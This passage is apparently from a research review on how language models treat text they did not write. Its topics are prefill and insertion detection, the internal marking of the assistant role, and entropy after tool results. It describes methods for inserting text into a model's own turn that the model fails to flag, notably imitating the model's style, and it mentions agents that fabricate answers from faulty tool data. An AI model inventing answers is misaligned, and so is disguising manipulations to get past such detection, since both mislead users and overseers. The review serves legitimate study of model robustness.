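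The difference appeared before the model had been trained on any of its own samples. G. and Lindsey found this surprising and suggest a feedback effect, in which training on assistant turns makes the model more confident in those turns, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still. Each version of the model read its own answers, so both the text and the model changed between stages. Having every version also read the same fixed answers would help separate these two changes.

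Style explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. When all five models were instructed to write and read as a pirate, or all as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also read its own text in eight different personas. Its entropy was lower when the reading and writing personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. A change of persona can thus make text less familiar to the model that wrote it.

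### How surprising input affects the next prediction

G. and Lindsey traced part of the entropy gap to the surprisal of the text a model reads. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context and recorded the entropy H of its next-token distribution. They then appended one token from a chosen rank in that distribution, with surprisal S, and recorded the entropy H′ at the next position. The relative change in entropy was roughly a linear function of the token's excess surprisal, which is the amount by which S exceeds H:

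(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the chat model at the start of a reply, the chat model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. The intercept β was close to zero for web text in both models but strongly negative in chat.

To illustrate, suppose H is 1 nat, a is 0.2 and β is −0.3 in chat and 0 elsewhere. These values are invented.

| Surprisal of the appended token | Next entropy in chat | Next entropy on web text |
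|---|---|---|
| 1 nat (as expected) | 0.7 nats | 1.0 nat |
| 2 nats | 0.9 nats | 1.2 nats |
| 3 nats | 1.1 nats | 1.4 nats |

When a model samples its own text, the average surprisal equals the entropy, so the average excess of surprisal over entropy is zero. For web text, the formula therefore predicts no change in entropy on average. For chat, it predicts a fall in entropy even when a token is as surprising as expected. Tokens from another source are often more surprising than the model expects, which counteracts this fall.

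The chat measurements came from 20 contexts, all at the start of the reply. The first word may determine much of how the answer opens, so the fall in entropy could be specific to that position. The formula also can't hold at every token of a long reply, because with the invented values, entropy would drop to less than 3% of its starting value after ten tokens.

A run of predictable tokens can lower entropy even without post-training. G. and Lindsey had the base model continue web text at different temperatures. Lower temperatures make sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. At a low temperature, the model produced mostly predictable tokens, and its entropy fell as the text went on. Entropy stayed roughly level at the normal temperature and rose at a high one. The model wrote the text in all three cases, so authorship can't explain the difference.

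An experiment on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, is evidence that surprisal causally affects the entropy of the next prediction. G. and Lindsey grouped activations by the surprisal of the incoming token and averaged each group. They then steered the model by pushing its activations in new contexts towards one of these averages. Steering towards the averages for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards those for unsurprising tokens lowered it. The activations also tracked the model's own entropy, but steering along the directions that tracked it had almost no effect. In chat, this moved the entropy by 0.04 nats, although the targets spanned 0.93 nats.

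These results leave open whether the model recognises its own writing or just becomes more confident after predictable text. Another test suggests that it does distinguish its own text from other text. G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with text from a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, in the same format. Even at equal surprisal or entropy, the activations that tracked these quantities pointed in nearly unrelated directions for the model's own text and the replacement. But the study doesn't establish that this internal difference affects the model's predictions. A more direct test would compare the model's entropy on passages by different authors with the same average surprisal.

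### Text that someone else puts into the model's turn

A prefill is a harder case because it carries the assistant's label even though the assistant didn't write it in that context. Chat models often settle on a topic before they produce the first word, so a prefill can conflict with what they were about to write. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as one to think of a food. For every request, the chat model's answers concentrated more on one topic than the base model's did.

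They then tested prefills such as "Haggis is" after both the matching specific request and the open one. After the open request, the prefill was off-policy because it committed the model to a topic it would probably not have chosen. In all eight topics, the chat model's entropy over the following text was higher after the open request. The base model showed the reverse. One sentence in the paper reverses the chat model's result, probably by mistake, since the section heading, figure caption and later discussion all describe off-policy entropy as higher.

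The two conditions also differ in the request, and an open request may lead to less predictable answers on any topic. A prefill on the model's own preferred food would have been a useful control. The reversal in the base model suggests that open requests do not always raise entropy, but the chat model may respond to them differently.

A model can also report that its answer was prefilled. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and asked it to judge at the end whether they had. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

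To find out how the model reached this verdict, the researchers changed the intermediate results it had stored for the user's request, which it uses when processing later tokens. They replaced the results for the open request with those for the specific request, so that a prefill about haggis now matched a request about haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, as long as the model had not begun to analyse the answer. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the request when asked, rather than relying on a result it computed while writing.

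The researchers also split the effect of this replacement into two parts. The part along the directions tracking surprisal and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. So the model's report of a prefill depends on a different mechanism from the one that links surprisal to entropy. An agent may become less certain after inserted text without reporting anything unusual.

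### How well models detect prefills

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could detect inserted text, using 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option, either at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether it had written all the previous assistant text.

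Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35% of the insertions that argued against its usual choice, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged untouched text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and untouched text, was therefore 55 to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, flagging 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted reply openings. Four of the eight models flagged almost nothing.

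In these tests, each model had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for a particular option. Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the text without changing the argument. The table's third column gives the factor by which rephrasing changed the odds of detection (the probability of detection divided by the probability of missing it). The last two columns give detection rates after more extreme rewriting, as pirate talk or as "uwu", a cute internet style with altered spelling.

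| Model | Ordinary insertions | Change in odds after rephrasing by another model | Detected as pirate talk | Detected as "uwu" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above chance | × 5.7 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Above chance | × 4.7 | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Above chance | × 22.7 | 36.7% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Above chance | × 0.99 | 55.3% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Near zero | – | 33.3% | 95.7% |
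| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Near zero | – | 0.4% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Near zero | – | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-coder | Near zero | – | 0.1% | 4.4% |

Style was an important clue for the three Claude models. Imitating their normal style reduced detection, the opposite of the effect of rephrasing. When the models first saw five examples of their normal answers and wrote the insertions in that style, Opus 4.5 flagged only 6% of inserted reasoning and no reply openings, down from about 35% for each. Some models that otherwise showed no apparent ability to detect insertions could do so when the style was strange enough. Wang and colleagues caution that extreme styles may lead a model to role-play, so those rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

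The standard question required an immediate answer of "me" or "not me". When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning that argued against its usual choice rose from 72% to 96%. A low score on the immediate question therefore doesn't show that a model can't detect the insertion.

Wang and colleagues measured whether the model flagged inserted text as foreign separately from whether its final answer followed or resisted that text. When inserted reasoning argued against its usual choice, Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6% of cases, often without flagging anything. In other cases, it flagged the inserted opening of a reply as foreign but still followed it. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

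The direction of the argument had a much stronger effect on resistance. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the inserted text argued against the model's usual choice than when it argued for it. Part of this difference comes from how resistance is measured, because a model that gives its usual answer counts as having gone along when the text argues for that answer. Having another model rephrase the text had no consistent effect on resistance, which suggests that models often return to a stable preference without recognising that someone else wrote the text.

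Questions about ethics and AI safety gave a similar result. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted it in 86.8% of cases, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell to 52.7%, close to chance. It tended to call the inserted position its own mistake or to blame a leading question.

In longer transcripts, the models' answers about authorship were less reliable. Opus 4.5 was good at separating its own turns from other models' turns in software-repair tasks but was near chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to say they had written successful repairs than failed ones. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all repair transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of transcripts, the testing software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed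 the results. Agent transcripts contain many such traces of the software that produced them, so correct answers there may depend little on recognising a writing style.

Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing single assistant turns in the same fixed conversations. Opus 4.6 had the best AUC of the 14 models, at 0.80. But when the researchers just asked models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned a replaced turn, and only rarely.

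### The same text in a different role

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same short, neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message. This is the reverse of replacing an assistant's turn, which changes the words and keeps the role. The model under test hadn't written any of the descriptions, so the experiment measures the effect of labelling a message as the model's own, not the effect of true authorship.

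The researchers ran 25 open models over the texts by teacher forcing. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's predictions in the assistant role and in each of the two external roles, user and system. They divided this by the divergence between the user and system roles. A ratio above 1 means the assistant label changes the predictions more than switching between the two external roles does.

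They also looked for an internal mark that sets the assistant version apart. A model had this mark if, in at least 80% of the texts, its activations for the user and system versions were closer to each other than either was to the assistant version. This had to hold in at least one layer after the first third of the model. Finally, they asked each model who had written the message.

| Group | Number of models | Median ratio of divergences |
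|---|---|---|
| No internal mark, no recognition | 12 | 0.46 |
| Internal mark, no recognition | 6 | 1.3 |
| Internal mark and recognition | 7 | 5.1 |

The assistant role had no special effect on predictions in almost half of the models, but it had a large effect in those that recognised their own messages. For comparison, the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text. This shifted the predictions by a median of 8% of the difference between the assistant and user roles in the models that recognised their own messages, compared with 81% in the models with neither mark nor recognition.

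Every model that recognised its own messages had the mark. To test whether the mark was responsible, Li and colleagues edited the activations of six of these seven models. At each layer, they replaced the assistant version's values along eight directions with those of the user version. The models then almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own, and only 6 to 26% of the divergence between the two roles remained. Editing random directions instead left 92 to 97% of the divergence.

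A large shift in predictions did not always change the answer. The edited models still gave the last number in the message, or the product of two unrelated numbers, correctly in at least 93% of cases, regardless of the message's role. The mark could matter when the right action depended on who had written the message. In a guessing game, a message said that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model should wait for a guess if the message carried the assistant label and make a guess if it carried the user label. Removing the mark from an assistant message made gpt-oss-120b switch from waiting to guessing in all 100 games under one set of instructions. The same edit did not change how Qwen3.8-27B played without reasoning, although the model stopped claiming to have written the message.

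Small details of the chat format can strongly affect these results. The standard format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the model's probability of claiming to have written such a message fell from 0.79 to 0.10 in the mode without reasoning. In the mode with reasoning, it still claimed 63% of them. Two other models had the internal mark without any extra formatting, so formatting is not the whole explanation.

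### Whether the results agree

The clearest finding shared by the experiments is that a shift in a model's predictions is separate from its ability to report a difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, six models had the internal mark but didn't recognise their own messages. G. and Lindsey found separate mechanisms for entropy and for reporting a prefill, and Wang and colleagues found that models often resisted inserted text without flagging it. Asking an agent whether a passage is its own is therefore a poor way to find out whether the passage affected it.

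Models used different cues to recognise their own text in these studies because the methods differed. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the same text appeared in different roles, so its wording couldn't distinguish them and models relied on the role label. In those by G. and Lindsey, the model compared its answer with the request, since a prefill and a genuine answer both have the assistant label. A sentence that someone inserts into an agent's own turn may therefore count as the agent's own by its label but as foreign by its style.

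The evidence on model size is less consistent. G. and Lindsey found that the effect of authorship increased steadily with size, but Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.42) between size and their measures of the assistant role. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the internal mark at every layer, while five models with 27 to 36 billion had none. Qwen3.8-27B had it and Qwen3.6-27B did not, although they share an architecture, which suggests that the difference comes from training. The two studies measured different things in different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a larger model separates its own text from other text more clearly.

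*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences inserted into a model's reasoning from outside with sentences the model produced itself when it sampled that step again. In decision-making tasks, the inserted sentences had small and unstable effects compared with the resampled ones. This is consistent with the finding that models often return to their usual answer after a prefill. Authorship alone may not explain the difference, because resampled sentences also tend to fit the preceding reasoning better.

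Entropy can also be higher when the decision is barely affected, because the wording can shift while the final choice stays the same. The studies measured entropy, divergence, reports and decisions in different settings, so they can't show how often this happens.

None of these experiments tests whether models follow the rule about actions and evidence. Lower entropy on a model's own text doesn't show that it does, because in the box game the mistaken model has lower entropy about what is in the box (0.33 nats) than the model that treats its choice as an intervention (0.69 nats). Low entropy can also be reasonable, since a model that has settled on an answer should be able to predict its own next words. A direct test would hide a fact from the model, let it guess, and compare its later predictions with those it makes after a well-informed person has made the same guess.

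The largest remaining gap in this research is how models respond to tool results. G. and Lindsey say they did not test contexts in which a model's own text alternates with tool outputs, retrieved documents and files, and do not know how the effect behaves there. Li and colleagues compared assistant, user and system messages, but not tool messages. Wang and colleagues used software-repair transcripts that contained many tool calls, but asked the models only whether they had written the assistant's turns.

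## What happens to the distribution just after a tool result arrives?

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning and want to know where an agent's predictions are uncertain. They usually measure entropy in the text the model writes after a result. Some report that entropy rises after a tool result and others that it falls, but they used different baselines, and their tools returned different kinds of results.

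### A rise after search results and program output

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy throughout the reasoning of agents that answered knowledge questions with a search engine and agents that solved computational problems with a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also tended to rise early in the reasoning, but stayed below the level that followed tool results. Search results raised entropy more than Python output did.

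The researchers attribute the rise to a distribution shift between the tool's text and the model's own reasoning. They explain the difference between the tools by noting that search engines return informative text, while Python returns deterministic numbers.

Their training method, ARPO, uses the rise to decide where an agent should try alternatives. For each question, the model first writes several complete trajectories, and the algorithm records the entropy of the first few tokens of each. After every tool result, the model writes the same number of tokens again, and the algorithm computes a score:

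Pₜ = α + β × ΔHₜ

Here ΔHₜ is the normalised change in entropy since the start of the trajectory, α is a base value, and β sets how much weight that change gets. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model writes several continuations from that point; otherwise it writes one. In the retail example, the agent might explain the refusal to James Li in one continuation and hand the case to a human colleague in another, and the rewards would show which worked better.

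Dong, Mao and colleagues report that ARPO outperformed methods that sample only complete trajectories, while using half as many tool calls. This result doesn't test their explanation for the rise in uncertainty, because trying alternatives where an agent is undecided can help regardless of why it is undecided.

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, trained an agent with ARPO and examined where it branched. They found that 56.5% of the high-entropy tool turns came in consecutive runs of up to six turns. As a result, 93.4% of the branches fell on one to three trajectories. Their new algorithm therefore lowers a trajectory's score as its number of consecutive branches grows. Before dividing up its budget, it also compares the entropy after tool results with the entropy after the question, allowing for either to be higher.

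Some of these runs would occur by chance, even though they look like drift. If high-entropy turns made up 34% of all tool turns and were scattered at random through long trajectories, about 56% of them would have another one next to them. The observed share is therefore evidence of clustering only if high-entropy turns make up less than 34% of tool turns. A hard question could also keep an agent undecided for several turns, even if no turn affected the next.

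### A fall in AlphaDiana

In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result. In their tests, entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether or not the agent's final answer was correct. A fall in entropy therefore does not show that an agent has interpreted a result correctly.

The two studies differ in almost every way. AIME 26 is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE-Verifiable contains very difficult questions with checkable answers.

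| | Dong, Mao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Not named in the description of the experiment | Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT |
| Tasks | Knowledge questions and computation | AIME 26, GPQA-Diamond and HLE-Verifiable |
| Agent software | One agent with a search engine, one with a Python interpreter | OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, which offer many tools |
| Entropy computed from | The whole vocabulary | The most likely tokens only, renormalised |
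| Position of the tokens | Throughout the reasoning | Counted from the tool result |

The last row may explain much of the disagreement. Dong, Mao and colleagues compared entropy after a tool result with entropy elsewhere in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues plotted entropy against the number of tokens since the result, so a fall in their curve means the model became more certain as it wrote. If entropy jumps when a result arrives and then declines, both descriptions are correct.

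How entropy is calculated could also matter. Zhou and colleagues used only the probabilities of the K most likely tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. In an invented example, two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% before a tool result. After it, one token has 40%, another has 10%, and fifty more have 1% each. With K set to 2, the estimates are as follows.

| Entropy, in nats | Before the result | After the result |
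|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 0.67 | 2.90 |
| Top two tokens, renormalised | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top two tokens, not renormalised | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The true entropy more than quadruples, but both shortened versions fall. The distortion shrinks as K grows and is negligible when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. It is greatest when a result spreads the probability over many tokens, the effect Dong, Mao and colleagues describe. In *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a version without renormalisation to choose where an agent should branch, and describe it as a proxy for ranking positions, not as an entropy.

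The agent software matters too. Zhou and colleagues also ran Gemma on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions combining text and images, and grouped the trajectories by their number of tool calls. With OpenClaw, mean entropy was highest in trajectories with one call and lower in those with more. With OpenCode, entropy in incorrect trajectories was highest at around four calls. These groups contain different trajectories, and probably questions of different difficulty, so they don't show how entropy changes within one trajectory.

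### Averages over whole stretches of reasoning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, used the same fine-tuning data and kinds of task as ARPO but averaged entropy over a longer stretch, all the reasoning between two tool results. They then subtracted the average before each call from the average after it. A language model rated each call as good or poor. The table gives the mean change in thousandths of a nat, assuming the paper used natural logarithms.

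| Tasks | Qwen3-8B, good calls | Qwen3-8B, poor calls | Llama-3.1-8B, good calls | Llama-3.1-8B, poor calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −37 | +18 | −41 | −1 |
| Knowledge questions | −14 | +38 | +1 | +33 |
| Deep search | −23 | +3 | −30 | +2 |

Entropy mostly fell after good calls and rose after poor ones. The paper calls the fall after good calls consistent, but entropy rose very slightly after Llama's good calls on knowledge questions. All the changes are small, and they are compatible with a brief jump at the start. If entropy rose by 0.5 nats over the first 20 tokens of a 400-token stretch, the average would rise by only 0.025 nats, and slightly lower entropy over the remaining tokens could cancel that.

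The table partly supports the claim that search results leave an agent less certain than Python output. For both models and both grades of call, the change in entropy was higher on knowledge questions than in mathematics. But deep search also relies on a search engine, and poor calls there hardly changed the entropy, so the type of tool can't be the whole explanation.

Most of an agent's uncertainty may lie outside the tokens that immediately follow tool results. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *APPO* that the positions with the highest entropy were spread throughout the reasoning rather than concentrated at tool calls. This is consistent with a rise in entropy after tool results, because few tokens come right after one. Suppose a 2,000-token trajectory contains three results. If the 50 tokens after each result are twice as likely as other tokens to have high entropy, they still account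 for only about 14% of the high-entropy tokens.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also had the model write new continuations from many positions. Positions with higher entropy did not reliably lead to more varied outcomes, and the researchers suggest that some peaks reflect a choice of wording that doesn't affect the task. A jump in entropy after a tool result may also reflect only a choice of wording.

### Errors, progress and ordinary turns

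A tool result may be an error message, a confirmation that an action worked, or a piece of information. An average over all of these can hide opposite effects. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, separated them using AppWorld, the collection of everyday digital chores in which Engländer and colleagues planted solutions. Each task comes with automatic checks, such as whether the right alarm is switched off. Ma and colleagues ran these checks after every turn and sorted the model's turns by the feedback that came before them:

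- An error turn follows an error message from a tool.
- A progress turn follows an action that increased the number of passed checks without an error.
- An ordinary turn follows feedback with no error and no change in the checks.

A lookup like the one for James Li's order doesn't change the database, so by this definition it leads to an ordinary turn, however informative the result is.

The researchers computed entropy over the whole vocabulary for the first 120 tokens after the feedback. To control for differences between tasks, they subtracted the entropy of ordinary turns from that of error or progress turns in the same trajectory. They also averaged within each trajectory before combining trajectories, so one with many tool calls could not dominate the result. For example, in one group of 75 incorrect agent trajectories studied by Zhou and colleagues, tool use made up 61% of all steps,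 but a single trajectory contained all of those tool-use steps.

The study covers Qwen3.5 models of three sizes (4, 9 and 35 billion parameters) and two training methods. GRPO gives each attempt at a task one reward for its outcome and compares that reward with those of other attempts at the same task. ProCredit also rewards individual turns for changes in the share of checks passed. The table shows differences from ordinary turns, in nats, with the standard deviation over three training runs. A dash marks values that the paper doesn't give as numbers.

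| Model and kind of turn | Tokens | Before training | After GRPO | After ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, error | 1–20 | +0.235 ± 0.034 | +0.129 ± 0.068 | +0.245 ± 0.027 |
| 4B, progress | 21–60 | – | −0.025 ± 0.019 | −0.093 ± 0.014 |
| 9B, progress | 21–60 | – | −0.037 ± 0.041 | −0.062 ± 0.011 |
| 9B, error | 61–120 | – | +0.065 ± 0.040 | −0.008 ± 0.021 |
| 35B, progress | 21–60 | −0.029 ± 0.022 | – | −0.080 ± 0.019 |
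| 35B, error | 61–120 | +0.080 ± 0.021 | – | +0.017 ± 0.010 |

The 4B model was clearly less certain at the start of error turns than at the start of ordinary ones. GRPO roughly halved this difference, while ProCredit preserved it. Part of the reduction may have occurred because GRPO made the model more certain everywhere. In the middle segment of ordinary turns, entropy fell from 0.57 nats before training to 0.24 after GRPO, but only to 0.37 after ProCredit.

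Progress turns had lower entropy than ordinary ones in the middle segment. At 4B, the difference was larger in all three ProCredit runs than in any of the GRPO runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20. At 9B, the two methods are hard to tell apart because the GRPO runs varied so much.

In the larger models trained with ProCredit, the uncertainty after errors was temporary. In the 9B model, entropy in error turns started above the ordinary level and had returned to it by the last 60 tokens. In the 35B model, entropy rose early and then fell, and training reduced the difference at the end from 0.080 to 0.017 nats.

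Ma and colleagues included only turns of at least 120 tokens. If an agent usually responds to a confirmation with a short turn that makes the next call, most of those turns are missing. Agents may also cause errors when they were already unsure, such as when they first use an app. Comparing turns within a trajectory doesn't remove this problem, because the error turns and ordinary turns still come from different moments.

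It is often reasonable for entropy to be higher after an error than after a confirmation, because the agent's last action failed and it has reason to consider several alternatives instead of continuing with its plan.

### Is distribution shift the cause?

Dong, Mao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, since G. and Lindsey found higher entropy after surprising tokens and on text from elsewhere. But Dong, Mao and colleagues measured only the entropy after a tool result. To support their explanation, they would also need to show that entropy rises most after the results to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

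Their comparison of search and Python doesn't show this. A program's output can be deterministic and still surprise the model, which often runs code because it can't work out the answer itself. The agent's next decision also differs between the tools. The obvious next step after a single number may be to write down the answer, whereas a page of search results gives the agent several leads to follow and so more reason to be undecided, even if nothing in the text is unusual.

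The first tokens of any new turn may also be uncertain, whatever came before, because the model has to choose what to do and many of the following words depend on that choice. G. and Lindsey's chat measurements fit this explanation, since entropy tended to fall at the start of a reply even without a tool result. Comparing the middle of a model's reasoning with the start of its next turn could therefore show a rise in entropy after any interruption.

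Dong, Mao and colleagues partly control for this by also comparing entropy after tool results with entropy at the start of the trajectory. The model begins a turn in both places, and entropy was often higher after tool results. However, the two turns involve different decisions. An agent may begin nearly every task with the same kind of plan, or even the same stock phrase, which would lower entropy at the start. The user's question is also inserted text, so the comparison isn't between inserted text and the model's own text.

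The ProCredit measurements control better for the effect of starting a turn, since every turn compared follows a tool result and that effect should largely cancel out. Before training, error turns and ordinary turns still differed by more than 0.2 nats at 4B, so the kind of result seems to matter. But an error message differs from other results in both wording and meaning, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

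A researcher could separate the possible causes by stopping an agent at one point and continuing from three versions of the next tool result:

- a record that the agent has already read, repeated word for word
- a new record in the database's wording
- the same new record after the model has rewritten it in its own words, with every fact intact

The researcher would then measure entropy at the first token of the agent's next turn, before the model has written anything that differs between the versions.

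| If the rise comes from | Expected entropy at the first token |
|---|---|
| Starting a new turn | About the same in all three versions |
| Unfamiliar wording | Highest after the new record in the database's wording |
| New information | Higher after both versions of the new record than after the repeated one |

All three causes may contribute. If so, the differences between the versions would show how much each one adds. One weakness of the experiment is that an agent rarely receives the same record twice, so the repetition could itself be confusing. Another is that the rewritten record might not look like database output. Measuring the surprisal of each version would at least show whether the rewriting made the text more predictable.

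The researcher would also need to compute the divergence between the next-token distributions after the original record and after the rewritten one, because even here entropy can stay the same when two tokens swap probabilities. A divergence close to zero would mean the wording had little effect on the next-token prediction.

### Measurements that come close

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, a 2026 paper on unstable reasoning, computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each next-token distribution and the one before it. At a tool boundary, the two distributions should differ even if nothing is wrong, because the model is predicting different kinds of text before and after it.

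*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) computes the average log-probability per token of an agent's answer with the full context, then again without the part that belongs to one tool. In one example, the average was −0.13 with the full context and −2.69 without the part for a document retrieval tool, so that part made the answer much more likely. However, the score covers only the answer the agent gave, not the turn that followed the tool result.

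*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) measures entropy by position within the commands that agents write, using 200 of the agents' own runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It does this to compare training methods, and it doesn't replace the terminal output before a command with another version.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of action probabilities comes closest to testing whether a fact affects an agent differently when it is inserted than when the model states it in its own words. But both versions of the tool result are inserted text, and the facts differ between them, so the comparison can only show how an agent responds to a changed fact.

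## Can a faulty tool result be recognised from the model's own probabilities?

Different tool failures call for different responses. If James Li's order record doesn't arrive because the database timed out, the agent should look it up again. If a complete record arrives with a false status, nothing in the record suggests a second lookup, and the agent has to compare it with something else, such as what the customer has said. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities can distinguish these two kinds of failure at the moment a result enters the context. This moment is worth examining because, in the 2026 study *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that invented an answer had accepted the faulty data when they first saw it, before any retry.

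### Two surprisals and 17 actions

Xu and colleagues compute the average surprisal of a tool result x in two contexts, then take the difference:

S₀(x) = −(1/n) log P(x | tool schema)

S₁(x) = −(1/n) log P(x | tool schema and trajectory)

G(x) = S₁(x) − S₀(x)

Here n is the number of tokens in the result. The tool schema is the formal description of the tool. The trajectory is everything before the result: the store policy, the customer's messages, and the earlier tool calls and their results. G is usually negative, because the trajectory makes a result easier to predict.

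An error message should have a high S₀, because the schema leads the model to expect a record. A well-formed record with one false value should look normal given the schema alone. The record should become less likely only when the context also includes the conversation that contradicts it, which would move G closer to zero.

Suppose a 400-token order record includes an identifier for the customer's payment method. The true identifier appeared earlier in the conversation, but a fault replaces it in the record with someone else's. The results might be as follows, in nats per token, using invented numbers.

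| Record | S₀ (schema only) | S₁ (schema and trajectory) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| True identifier | 0.79 | 0.25 | −0.54 |
| False identifier | 0.79 | 0.31 | −0.48 |

The model assigns the false identifier a low probability when its context includes the trajectory, because the correct identifier already appears there. The schema alone gives no basis for predicting one identifier over the other.

The other measure is the probability of each possible next action. The model's next-token distribution gives the probability that it will start a tool call, and the probabilities of the tool names divide this among the 16 tools. The remaining probability is that of replying to the customer. Xu and colleagues also add up the probabilities within each of two groups of tools: two that reread the shop's current data, and seven write tools, which change it.

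### Four versions of the same result

The experiment used the retail tasks of τ²-bench and the model Qwen3-8B. Each task comes with a reference sequence of correct actions, which Xu and colleagues replayed against the real database. They stopped at the first order lookup after the opening call and prepared up to four versions of the lookup's result.

| Version | Change to the result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
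| True record | None | 53 |
| Error message | The environment's own error text replaces the whole record | 53 |
| False status | Another of the seven legal order statuses replaces the true one | 46 |
| False identifier | A well-formed payment identifier that isn't the customer's replaces the true one | 37 |

Only 53 of the 114 tasks were suitable. Among other requirements, a task needed at least one more action after the lookup and a true record that didn't already conflict with what the customer believed. All versions of a task were identical before the lookup, so any difference in the measures came from the lookup result.

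### What the surprisals show

The next table gives the number of cases in which each measure was higher than for the true record in the same task.

| Version | S₀ rose | G rose |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| False status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| False identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

The error message was less likely under the schema in every case. It was also much shorter than a record, but length doesn't explain the result, because scoring only the first token separated the versions equally well. However, a detector is least useful for this kind of failure, because ordinary software can check for an explicit error message without a language model.

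Both kinds of false value raised S₀ in about half the cases, as one would expect if the schema gave the model no way to recognise them. Whether the false identifier raised G depended almost entirely on whether the true identifier was already in the context. G rose in 30 of the 31 cases where it was, and in none of the six where the agent had not yet opened the customer's profile. This fits a more general tendency, noted in *When Context Misleads* (2026), for language models to give a word a higher probability if it appeared earlier in the prompt, even if it is only a distractor. So G may partly measure whether the record repeats the expected string, which doesn't require the model to understand that two facts conflict.

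The false status had no clear effect on G. Customers usually describe their orders in ordinary words, so the model has to infer that "it hasn't shipped yet" conflicts with "delivered". G stayed flat in six of the 14 cases where the model could rule out the false status only by applying the store's policy. The pattern was similar in eight cases where nothing in the context ruled out the false status, so no detector could have found the error from the context.

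### How the next action changes

After the true record, the model was usually almost certain what to do next, with a median entropy over the 17 actions of about 0.005 nats out of a maximum of 2.83. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the most likely action only among the 22 tasks where this entropy was at least 0.01 nats. This leaves out some large shifts, since the false status raised the entropy to more than 0.5 nats in two of the excluded tasks.

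| Version | Most likely action changed | Probability of reading again: cases where it rose minus cases where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 15 of 22 | +32 (of 53) |
| False status | 6 of 20 | +3 (of 46) |
| False identifier | 0 of 16 | +13 (of 37) |

An error message made the agent more likely to read the data again. With the true record, the probability of doing so was already above 99% in 35 of the 53 cases, perhaps because the agent still had something else to look up. The error message raised the probability in all 18 of the other cases, often from below 50% to almost 100%.

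The agent also often became more certain after an error. Entropy fell below 0.01 nats in 15 of the 22 tasks that started above that level. In AppWorld, Ma and colleagues found higher entropy at the start of turns that followed an error, but they measured it over tokens, and an agent can be sure which tool to call next while still being unsure how to word its reasoning. The tool the agent switches to distinguishes error messages from false statuses better than entropy does. Across the lookup and later calls, Xu and colleagues found that the most likely action changed 28 times after an error message and 15 times after a false status. After an error message, 16 of the changes were to a tool that reads the data again, including 14 repeats of the failed lookup. After a false status, none were to a reading tool and nine were to a write tool, eight of them to the same one.

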